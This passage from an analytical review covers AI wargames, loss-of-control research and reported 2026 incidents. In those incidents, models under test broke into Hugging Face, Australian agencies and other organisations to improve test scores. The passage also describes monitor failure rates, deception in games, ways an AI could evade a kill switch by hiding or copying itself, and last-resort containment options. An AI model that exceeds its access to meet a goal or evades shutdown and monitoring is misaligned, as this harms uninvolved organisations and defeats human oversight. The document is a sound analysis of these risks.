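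No model chose one of the eight options that conceded something to the rival, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which happened in about 7 percent of moves. Nuclear threats didn't produce concessions either, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

#### Caution that invited an invasion

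The Taiwan game had almost the opposite result. In December 2023, nine people played a committee of senior US officials, and GPT-4 separately played the same nine officials. Staff members played China against each committee. The crisis began when a US destroyer broke down near the Taiwan Strait and Chinese vessels surrounded it.

The human committee authorized lethal force if it was needed to reach the ship, sent naval escorts through a blockade and threatened a major Chinese bank. GPT-4's responses favored diplomacy, defensive measures and contingency plans, some of which the human players said they would have adopted if anyone had suggested them. The model also did not answer some of the questions it received. China backed down when it faced the human committee, but when it faced GPT-4 it seized Taiwan's Kinmen and Matsu islands and prepared to invade Taiwan itself.

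This is only one game, and Jaffer and Jones acknowledge its weaknesses. The players representing China were Americans who had not been fully separated from the human committee's discussions, so they may have found the committee's threats more convincing for reasons unrelated to the threats themselves. But the result is a useful warning against scoring a model only by how much it escalates. GPT-4 would score well for its restraint, even though the islands fell. GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games failed in much the same way, because its rivals learned that they could pressure it.

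In the Arctic game of November 2025, a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and the AI playing Russia kept up the pressure without open conflict. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned crude exports and staged media footage. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons. One expert found the AI's behavior logical and measured, and added that people don't always associate those qualities with the Kremlin. NSI attributes much of this caution to the prompt, which explicitly penalized escalation.

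### Where the escalation comes from

These experiments have produced conflicting results on whether language models are dangerously aggressive. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and, according to Payne, found the models significantly more aggressive. Jaffer and Jones, however, found GPT-4 more cautious than people.

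League and Dawson argue that nobody has isolated the cause of the escalation. Payne looks for it in the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks in April 2026, point to the training text, which contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect the design of the games, because their own AI players launched nuclear weapons only when one side had an explicit goal. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a list, and either difference might matter.

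| | Models write their own moves | Models choose from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Models set their own goals | League and Dawson, first two versions: no war | No result from these experiments |
| Designers set the goals | League and Dawson, third version: nuclear launches | Payne: frequent nuclear use; Rivera and colleagues: nuclear use rare in most models |

The table supports two modest conclusions. Nuclear use does not require a list of actions, because nuclear weapons were used in League and Dawson's third version, which had no list. A goal set by the designers is also not enough to cause nuclear use, because the AI in the Arctic game had Russian priorities to pursue and stayed below open conflict. The entries differ in their models and scenarios as well as their rules, so comparing them proves little else.

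League and Dawson propose filling in the whole table with a single fixed model and a single scenario, which would take a few hundred runs. Repeating one design would not help on its own, because every run would share that design's bias. They also want to know when a model is responding to the game rather than repeating memorized history. In their Napoleonic wargames, for example, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the board.

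Escalation probably depends on both the model and the game, so a general claim that "AI escalates" leaves out most of what an official would need to know. Payne's three models behaved differently under the same rules, and GPT-5.2 behaved differently with and without a deadline. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that prompting in a language other than English can strengthen a model's safety in a board-game simulation.

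#### A safety case for the game

Mark Riedl and Glenn Matlin argued in 2026 that such games need an auditable safety case before they inform policy. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it is auditable if outsiders can check each step. The two had earlier worked together on *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), about language models in open-ended wargames.

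For a wargame, that would plausibly mean recording the exact model and prompts, publishing every run, and showing that the conclusion holds under small changes in wording. Payne has released his code and data, as have Rivera and colleagues, so auditors could already do much of this. The Arctic game would be harder to audit because its AI explained what its moves achieved, but not why it chose them over the alternatives. More explanation might not solve that, because a model's stated reasons are not always what produced its choice.

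League and Dawson favor judging AI players against human players, who are also biased and inconsistent, rather than against perfection. That is fair for a seminar or a teaching game. But if a ministry uses the results to decide how much authority to give a real system, the stricter standard is easier to defend, because an error in the game could become an error in the system's orders.

### When the system accepts correction

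In all of these experiments, the systems stayed in their assigned roles but made poor decisions, sometimes resorting to nuclear weapons and sometimes giving in too easily to an opponent. People can correct such a system by changing its goal, penalizing escalation as NSI did, slowing it down, or requiring an officer's approval before it acts.

Each of those remedies depends on the system accepting it. The drone in Hamilton's story would treat the approving officer as an obstacle, so adding more approvals would give it more reasons to attack. The experiments with language models can't show whether a real system would do anything similar, because none of them includes a commander who orders the model to stop. For the same reason, the absence of disobedience in the 150 simulations by Rivera and colleagues is not evidence that the models would obey such an order.

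The deception in Payne's games doesn't fill this gap. Once a crisis turned nuclear, Claude often acted more violently than it had announced, but it was misleading an enemy in a game that let every player signal one thing and do another. A model that does this may still report honestly to the people it works for. A peaceful record isn't reassuring either, since a model that never fires a missile might resist being switched off.

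A fairly small change to Payne's design could test this directly. Partway through a game that a model is winning, its own government would order a ceasefire, and the researchers would record whether the model complied and whether it reported truthfully what its forces were doing. Because GPT-5.2 behaved differently under deadlines, the researchers could give the order at several points, including the last turn before the deadline.

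## Defense studies of warning, containment and recovery

Researchers at think tanks and universities have also studied what governments could do about an AI system that does not obey orders. Almost all of this work is written analysis, without players. Ross Gruetzemacher, who also helped design Intelligence Rising, wrote *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). He organizes the response roughly as computer security teams do after a break-in: detect the problem, verify it, contain it, remove the cause and restore service. Most of the studies he builds on were less than a year old when he wrote.

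### Seven warning signs

Intelligence agencies watch for steps that an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as moving fuel to the front. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology. An *indicator* is a behavior that could in theory signal a loss of control, and an *indication* is documented evidence that the behavior has occurred. They list seven indicators:

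- scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating users or operators
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing a goal that fitted the training but not a new situation
- drifting away from intended behavior over time

Their scale runs from Level 0, with no indications, to Level 5, where controls have failed and harm is widespread. At Level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in deployed systems or several research findings about the same indicator. Level 3 means a consistent pattern across deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, measurable harm, strategic concealment, and three or more indicators in a single case.

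Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed systems. By their definitions, then, the world had passed Level 1 by February 2026. That makes each further indication less informative. Suppose one system in a thousand is heading for a serious loss of control, and every such system deceives its operators first. If a fifth of harmless systems also deceive their operators occasionally, only about one in 200 deceptive systems is dangerous. People would soon ignore an official who raised the alarm every time a system deceived its operators.

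The levels can also conflict. A laboratory test in which one model schemed, deceived and resisted shutdown would meet a condition of Level 4, but an indication seen only in research belongs at Level 1. The scale works best if trouble builds up slowly, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* about their report quotes Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." The scale is less suited to the sudden part, because one very capable system could cause a disaster before smaller incidents formed a pattern.

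*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo, 2025) focuses on external factors, such as what people use an AI system for and in what environment, because researchers understand so little about how a model's capabilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control. This is a more practical starting point for a government, because an inspector can find out whether an agent has access to the controls of a water system without working out what the agent is trying to do.

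In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out that detecting a loss of control relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may behave differently in tests than in use, and open-source copies run with hardly any oversight.

Monitoring inside the companies has also had large gaps. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 12 some of the time, and 20 never. Repeating the check would help with the 12, but a developer would need a different kind of monitor for the 20.

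### Deciding that it is an emergency

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The lack of such thresholds also stalled the European cabinets in the FlowGPT sessions. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had already proposed agreeing on triggers in advance, along with regular drills, a hotline staffed by specialists, resident inspectors at AI companies and a dedicated federal unit. They noted that the US National Preparedness Report did not cover risks from AI. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 does list AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Officials still have to decide when an AI incident has become an emergency.

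Under an internal OpenAI rule reported by Axios, when a monitor flags a dangerous agent, staff must pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff who are unsure must therefore pause the agent, whereas a cabinet that is unsure usually keeps deliberating. The rule is sensible for a company because pausing one agent causes little disruption. A government would need far more confidence in its alarms before applying the rule to a national network.

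Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by the response they justify. A Class 0 incident does not justify significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, and the response affects one data center at most. Class 1 justifies such restrictions, and Class 2 justifies a widespread emergency shutdown. He suggests that a government should move to a higher class once the incident's damage exceeds roughly the damage that containment itself would cause.

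This is a good way to rule out absurd responses, but damage already done is the wrong thing to measure. Let $D$ be the further harm that the incident will cause if nobody stops it, $p$ the chance that containment stops it, and $C$ the harm from containment. Acting is worthwhile if

$$pD > C.$$

If containment has only one chance in four of working, the harm it could prevent must be more than four times the harm it does for it to be worthwhile. But waiting for past damage to reach $C$ can be disastrous. If total damage doubles every day, a government that waits one day too long suffers as much damage in that day as in the whole incident before it.

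The classes also fit poorly with Gruetzemacher's definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be "extremely costly" or impossible. He says incidents in every class can be extremely costly to bring under control, yet his example of Class 0 is an event a developer can trivially stop without help. Such an event might do great damage before anyone notices, but that damage is not part of the cost of regaining control.

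### Circuit breakers and escalation

Containment aims to halt the incident, even if the AI survives. Gruetzemacher identifies five things that an AI operating worldwide would depend on, roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would do: data centers, networks, robots, factories and power. The appropriate method depends on whether the loss of control is accidental, where many systems may interact too fast for anyone to supervise, or adversarial, where an AI deliberately undermines human control.

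| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic shutoffs, isolation, required human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
| 2 | Coordinated shutdowns in many countries | Shutdown of power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

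Circuit breakers trip automatically and are easy to reset, as when a nuclear reactor shuts itself down or a stock exchange halts trading after a steep fall in prices. Escalation requires a deliberate decision at each step, and more senior officials make those decisions as the measures become harsher. Officials keep each measure in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher argues that governments could introduce breakers now with little political difficulty. That is probably true for a single company or data center, but false alarms become a serious problem on a larger scale. A breaker that checks once a minute and gives one false alarm per million checks would still trip falsely about every two years. A data center could tolerate that, but a country would not accept losing its networks so often. Gruetzemacher also considers breakers generally unsuitable for Class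 2.

He also wants a breaker to disconnect the system if the breaker itself is compromised. Engineers call such a design fail-safe, but disconnection is safe only if people can do without the service. A hospital's network might need to keep running in a restricted form. Otherwise, an attacker could shut down the hospital just by damaging its breaker.

Breakers also wouldn't help with the slowest kind of accident in Gruetzemacher's scheme, in which people come to depend on AI over many years and lose the skills to manage without it. No sudden change would trip the breaker, and by then people might be unable to cope with a shutdown.

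A bigger difficulty is that officials must know whether they face an accident or an adversary to choose the right column of the table. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, though he acknowledges that recognizing the difference matters. He also describes accidents in which many systems coordinate so closely that they resemble an adversary. The players in Robot Insurgency faced silent agents with unknown aims, so they could not have used the table to decide what to do. If officials mistake an adversary for an accident, they may reset the breakers and let it back in. The opposite mistake would keep essential services offline for too long. One reasonable compromise would be to start with easily reversed measures but require a check before reversing them.

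Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. Gruetzemacher expects that, without major new regulation, only developers will be able to stop an adversarial incident while it is still in Class 0. He therefore wants them to write their own incident plans, with internal breakers and rules for reporting worrying behavior.

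### Three measures of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers a scenario in which ordinary containment has failed. The AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. The study covers only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. This excludes many better options, such as cutting the power to a particular data center.

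#### Electromagnetic pulses

In Vermeer's version of this option, which players in Robot Insurgency also raised, the pulses would come from nuclear explosions high above the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150.

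Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centers may have similar protection. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people need it as much as the AI does, and they would have to fight on without it if the AI recovered. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, because it would work only if the pulses destroyed enough equipment, enough weapons were available, the AI suffered more than humanity, and no other nuclear power retaliated.

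#### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would have to stop the AI from spreading and from coordinating its copies. Vermeer examines three ways to attempt it.

The largest network operators could stop directing traffic, but the US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably outside the country. Shutting down the central servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, looks easier. Twelve organizations run them, nine American and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many lookups would keep working for about a day, and the system exists mainly for people's convenience, so a capable AI might not need it. The third method is to disconnect networks physically. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection impossible in any useful time because there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet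 and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned, although cutting the busiest connections would slow traffic.

An internet shutdown would face formidable obstacles and probably would not be fully effective. If it succeeded, it would disrupt finance, public safety, industrial controls and the armed forces. It also would not remove the AI, and people would have to organize its removal without the internet.

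#### AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to release specialized AI tools. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up computing power that the rogue AI needs. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find the rogue AI and delete it.

These tools would do less direct damage than the other two options, but people could lose control of them as well. Strict limits on a hunter could reduce that risk, but might also make it lose to an opponent that has none. One reason for optimism, according to Vermeer, is that the government could give its hunter entire data centers, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from many places. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative.

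Vermeer suggests combining the measures, for example by using AI tools first, then shutting down the internet, with the pulses as a last resort. The tools would go first because the later measures would take away the networks and computers they need. Even the combination might fail, so Vermeer puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and on planning with other countries beforehand.

#### How bad the threat would have to be

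Measures that could kill large numbers of people make sense only against a worse threat. Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon studied the worst case, human extinction, in an earlier RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They analyzed scenarios without players, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) presents the study as a set of wargames. The team examined three ways AI might contribute to extinction: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate damage to the climate.

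According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the team concluded that extinction caused by AI is possible but extremely difficult, and that pandemics are a more serious route to it than nuclear war or climate change. The AI would need a harmful objective, control over important systems and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem more tangible concerns than "AI doom".

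*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that an AI could cause extinction much more easily once humans had lost control. An AI that already ruled a population could make people do the work and would have no need to hurry. This objection does not make losing control more likely, but it makes studies of each weapon in isolation less reassuring. It also creates a problem for Vermeer's last-resort options, which assume an imminent threat. An AI that took its time might never look dangerous enough to justify them, even when its control was nearly complete.

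### Making sure it is gone

If officials lift containment while the AI still exists somewhere, the crisis can start again. After an accident, removing the cause may only require switching off the mechanism the systems used to coordinate. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until someone has checked them.

An adversary is much harder to remove because it may try to survive, and one remaining copy could be enough for it to do so. Suppose searchers have a 99 percent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. They would find all of 100 copies only about 37 percent of the time, and would almost certainly miss at least one of 1,000. They also would not know whether they had missed any, since a search that finds nothing more looks the same either way.

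Gruetzemacher would use hunter AI after containment, because hunter AI cannot quickly cut off what the rogue AI depends on. But a hunter could not easily reach machines that containment has disconnected. Someone would have to carry the hunter to those machines or reconnect them in small, supervised groups. This would take time, and the whole country would be waiting for its networks. The most reliable alternative is to keep the old equipment offline permanently and replace it. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the incident has come close to ending civilization.

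### Recovery and resilience

Recovery is slow if containment has damaged the systems that recovery depends on. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could badly disrupt supply chains, and that losing electricity would be worse. He would judge a recovery partly by whether it restores democratic government and leaves people free to change course later, so permanent emergency powers would count as a failure even if electricity returned quickly.

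Most of what would help must be in place beforehand, so Gruetzemacher puts much of his effort into resilience, in two forms. One makes containment less harmful through measures such as reserve food supplies, secure sources of medicine and spare power capacity. This reduces $C$ in the inequality above, so leaders could act earlier and on weaker evidence. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience as part of a country's competitive strategy on AI. That argument may persuade officials who care little about rogue systems.

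The other form tries to keep containment possible however capable an AI becomes. Gruetzemacher draws on work by Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater, who argue that security engineers can rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not overcome. For example, large power stations could have physical shutoffs that no software can override, and robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their permission to operate. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a commentary on their paper, adds that such defenses would protect against attacks by people using an obedient superintelligence.

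Renewable permissions would not require anyone to reach each machine, as a physical switch would. But if a crisis cut off the robots that deliver medicine from whoever issues the permissions, those robots would stop too. The issuer would also hold the power over civilians that worried some players in Robot Insurgency.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper, gives reasons to doubt Gruetzemacher's view that resilience is politically tractable where robots are concerned. It compares projected numbers of robots and AI users with the size of the federal workforce, describes what individuals, organized groups and states could do with hijacked robots, and proposes a framework for managing the risk. In its main example, robots, drones and driverless vehicles attack fuel storage near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach and block the roads. The attack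 would endanger about a million people and disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity.

Vermeer and colleagues think most robots will bring more benefits than risks. They worry mainly about machines that combine general intelligence with mobility, dexterity and onboard computing. They recommend designing robots for safety and for specialized tasks, setting security standards, and banning the most dangerous combinations. But they found few if any comprehensive restrictions on such combinations that would not threaten economic competitiveness. A country that restricts them early may therefore lose business to one that does not.

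### What players asked for and what exists

| Players' request | What the studies offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown of machines | Physical shutoffs and renewable permissions | Manufacturers and operators must install them before a crisis |
| Rapid analysis and attribution | Better tests, mandatory reporting, specialist staff | A reliable way to recognize an adversarial AI |
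| Backups for food and health care | Research on feeding people after a catastrophe | Government action |
| Trusted communications | A warning that people may have to coordinate without the internet | A working plan |
| Estimates of side effects | Classes based on the damage containment would do | Actual figures for particular measures |
| International cooperation | Shutdown protocols agreed in advance | Agreement among governments |
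| Counterattack on AI agents worldwide | Pulses, internet shutdown, hunter AI | Any option likely to work reliably |
| Understanding a silent AI's aims | Nothing specific | Any known method |

Engineers and diplomats know roughly how to begin on most of the list, though much of it would be expensive. They don't know how to begin on the last two rows. Officials can cut the power to one infected data center, but Vermeer found no dependable weapon against an AI that has spread everywhere.

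The studies cover a rogue AI's aims even less. Vermeer deliberately leaves out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade one. Gruetzemacher suggests strong defenses could deter a rogue AI by making a takeover harder to plan. That might work on an AI that weighs its chances and prefers to wait, but he also says an AI expecting imminent replacement may take significant risks. Officials would need to know the AI's aims to tell which kind they are facing.

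The studies' agreement on these gaps is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small group of people produced much of the work. Michael Vermeer helped write the reports on Robot Insurgency, extinction, robots and last-resort measures, and Gruetzemacher reviewed the last-resort report before publication. Still, Vermeer's doubts about electromagnetic pulses are based on physical estimates that other researchers can check.

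The players would soon have needed a way to decide when it was safe to turn everything back on, which Smith and colleagues do not list. The exercise ended before that decision, with the agents still spreading. A third turn could start with the agents apparently gone, the networks still down and hospitals running short of supplies. The committee would then have to say what evidence it would need before reconnecting the country.

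## How the exercises compare with the incidents of 2026

When RAND wrote *Robot Insurgency*, there was no known real case of an AI system choosing its own target and breaking into it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing did this to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organization from start to finish on their own. They distinguish it from a Chinese espionage campaign in 2025, in which people directed Anthropic's model Claude, and from a test in which a simulated user told Claude to break out of its environment.

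### Who knew what in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work. The dates below come mainly from Covino and colleagues.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About the 9th | Not yet involved | Models start trying to leave the test environment |
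| 11th to 13th | Staff detect an intrusion and stop it | Has not found the escape |
| 16th | Announces an attack by an autonomous agent system | Has not found the escape |
| 18th or 19th | Still investigating | Finds evidence of the escape |
| 21st | Investigating jointly with OpenAI | Announces that its own models did it |

Hugging Face was only partly right about who attacked it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company recognized that an AI agent system had run the whole attack, but it did not know which model was behind it. It proposed either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both possibilities suggest that a person was behind the attack. Hugging Face did not raise the possibility that a developer had lost track of its own models.

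Robot Insurgency could not show whether people would suspect a rogue AI without a hint from the organizers. Hugging Face's staff know far more about AI than most cabinets do, and even they seem to have looked for a person rather than an AI, though this is only one case.

The accounts don't quite settle who noticed the activity first. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team discovered it internally, but gave no date. Covino and colleagues say OpenAI discovered it several days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack, but they still list the order of events among the questions Congress should ask.

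### The rehearsed crisis and the real one

| | Robot Insurgency | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Time to attribution | One week | About ten days from the intrusion to OpenAI's statement |
| Motive | Unknown | A better test score |
| Spread | Digital systems worldwide | Two companies' systems and four accounts elsewhere |
| Harm | 26 deaths at the start, then growing disruption | Access to some internal datasets and credentials |
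| Who ended it | Nobody, by the end of the exercise | The two companies |
| The state's role | The president's advisers decide | Hugging Face informed law enforcement |

The two delays are similar, but the attribution came from a different source. Hugging Face could not identify the model from its log of more than 17,000 events, but OpenAI could because the models were its own. Better forensic work by the victim might therefore have made little difference, whereas early checks by all leading developers of their own tests might have found the source within days. The players in Robot Insurgency apparently did not propose such checks, which are a no-regret action because they take little effort and even a negative result would narrow the list of suspects.

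Attribution also depended on OpenAI choosing to come forward. Covino and colleagues found no federal requirement to report incidents involving a company's internal models, and they think the harm probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the California, Illinois and New York laws. If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face might still be looking for a criminal. A hostile government would have had good reason to stay silent, so the July case makes attribution look easier than it would be after a Chinese attack.

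#### A test score as a motive

The test asked the models to exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI, the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and broke in to get them, "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal."

In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to understand the agents' psychology so that they could perhaps communicate with them. In the July incident, there was nothing to negotiate because the people who had set the test could explain the motive, and ending the test would probably have removed it. The closest match in the defense literature is Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone, which also broke the rules to earn points. But the drone attacked the person overseeing it, and OpenAI has not described any attack on its staff.

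The activity was large even though its motive was narrow. About 700 agents took part, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and used one as a relay and another for storage. OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage to those services, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software.

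The incident was a deviation on the Apollo team's scale, since nobody has suggested damage anywhere near $1.4 billion. It is harder to place on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, which separates behavior in research from incidents in deployed systems, because the models were still being tested when they broke into a real company.

#### The analysis that commercial models refused

Players in Robot Insurgency asked for rapid analysis of AI attacks, and Hugging Face had that capability when it was attacked. Its AI tools helped flag the intrusion, and its analysis agents reconstructed the attack in hours. The company says this work would usually have taken days.

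Hugging Face first submitted the attacker's commands and malicious code to leading commercial models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data in-house.

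The players had expected that the obstacle would be a shortage of government expertise or a lack of arrangements with AI companies. Hugging Face had the expertise and could access the commercial models, but it had no prior permission to use them for this purpose. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders more access. Hugging Face does not blame safeguards as such. It advises vetting a capable model in advance and having it ready to run on one's own machines.

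That advice is awkward for a government, because a national security agency investigating a suspected Chinese attack might be reluctant to rely on a Chinese model, even one running on the agency's own computers. It would need either an American open-weight model good enough for the work or agreements with American companies that take effect before the crisis. Covino and colleagues recommend such agreements, with special access for agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

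The July analysis also shows the limits of the kind of analysis the players wanted. It established what the attacker had done and which credentials it had touched, but not whose model it was, so a committee in the Situation Room with an equally good analysis could still have disagreed about China.

### Incidents that went unnoticed

OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, while OpenAI reviewed more of its models' activity. Both companies found incidents from earlier in the year. A week after the statement, the UK AI Security Institute caught another during a routine test.

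| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one outside organization | January 2026 | A second, wider search by Anthropic |
| Anthropic, three outside organizations | From April | A review that began on July 23 |
| OpenAI, Australian health statistics | June | An OpenAI review in August |
| OpenAI, New South Wales fire statistics | June | The same wider review |
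| UK AI Security Institute | July 25 to 28 | The institute's security team |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 reviewed test runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open by mistake. Two of the organizations had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings.

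The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs, after copying credentials and getting into a database. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded again that everything was staged. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

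Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over the following weeks. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* later added two alignment problems, one of them motivated reasoning. The later explanation fits Opus 4.7 better, because that model had worked out the truth about the test and continued, so a false belief cannot fully excuse it.

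The January case also shows how easily a search can miss an incident. Anthropic missed it in its first search, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and found no further cases when it widened the search to 481 million transcripts. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into another organization's system during a test. This happened about half a year before the attack on Hugging Face, which people had thought was the first of its kind.

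The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had helped run the FlowGPT sessions for European cabinets, had an incident of its own in July. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations across 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI security, quotes AISI's finding that the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, harmed nobody. AISI staff contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

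AISI's rate was 8 percent, and Anthropic's was about one run in 23,500. The difference is weak evidence about whose models are safer, because the tests and the counting methods differed. AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins and ran most of its tests without a connection. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI also had not explicitly told its agents what they could not do online. The contrast suggests that access matters a great deal, which supports the Apollo team's advice to concentrate on what an AI system can reach.

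#### Australia hears through a public inbox

In June, OpenAI's models gained access to non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal while looking for statistics to answer questions in an internal test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The information the models accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that they had reached patient records.

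OpenAI discovered the breach in August and notified officials on September 10, 10 to 40 days later. It sent the warning to a public inbox, according to AFP's *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach 'obviously unacceptable'*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay and how the warning was sent. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. Days later, it disclosed that a model had also taken unpublished fire statistics from a New South Wales agency in June. State officials had learned of this only the day before the disclosure.

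In the exercises, officials always know that something has happened, even when they don't know who did it or how serious it is. In June, the Australian government didn't know that anyone had entered its systems, so it had no crisis to manage.

### Bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI's statement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

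The switch would probably have changed little in July. Tom's Hardware describes a power that applies when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, and OpenAI's prototype was an internal system that had not caused such harm. OpenAI could presumably have ended its own test at any time, but for about a week it did not know it needed to.

The bill would also require companies to report incidents, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), and this provision is more relevant here than the kill switch. Its usefulness depends on whether it covers models still being tested, which caused every AI incident in the table above. Because companies can't report incidents they haven't found, the reporting deadline would also need to run from the date of discovery.

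Semafor objects that a clever model might resist a switch by hiding its motives, disabling the switch or copying itself across the internet. Copying is the most serious of these for the bill, because a developer's switch works only on computers the developer controls. The players in Robot Insurgency asked instead for a way to stop infected robots, vehicles and industrial machines. Even a fully compliant developer could not provide that once agents were running elsewhere.

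Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further and halt AI development, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). That would remove the need to catch each escape, but a halt in the United States alone would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

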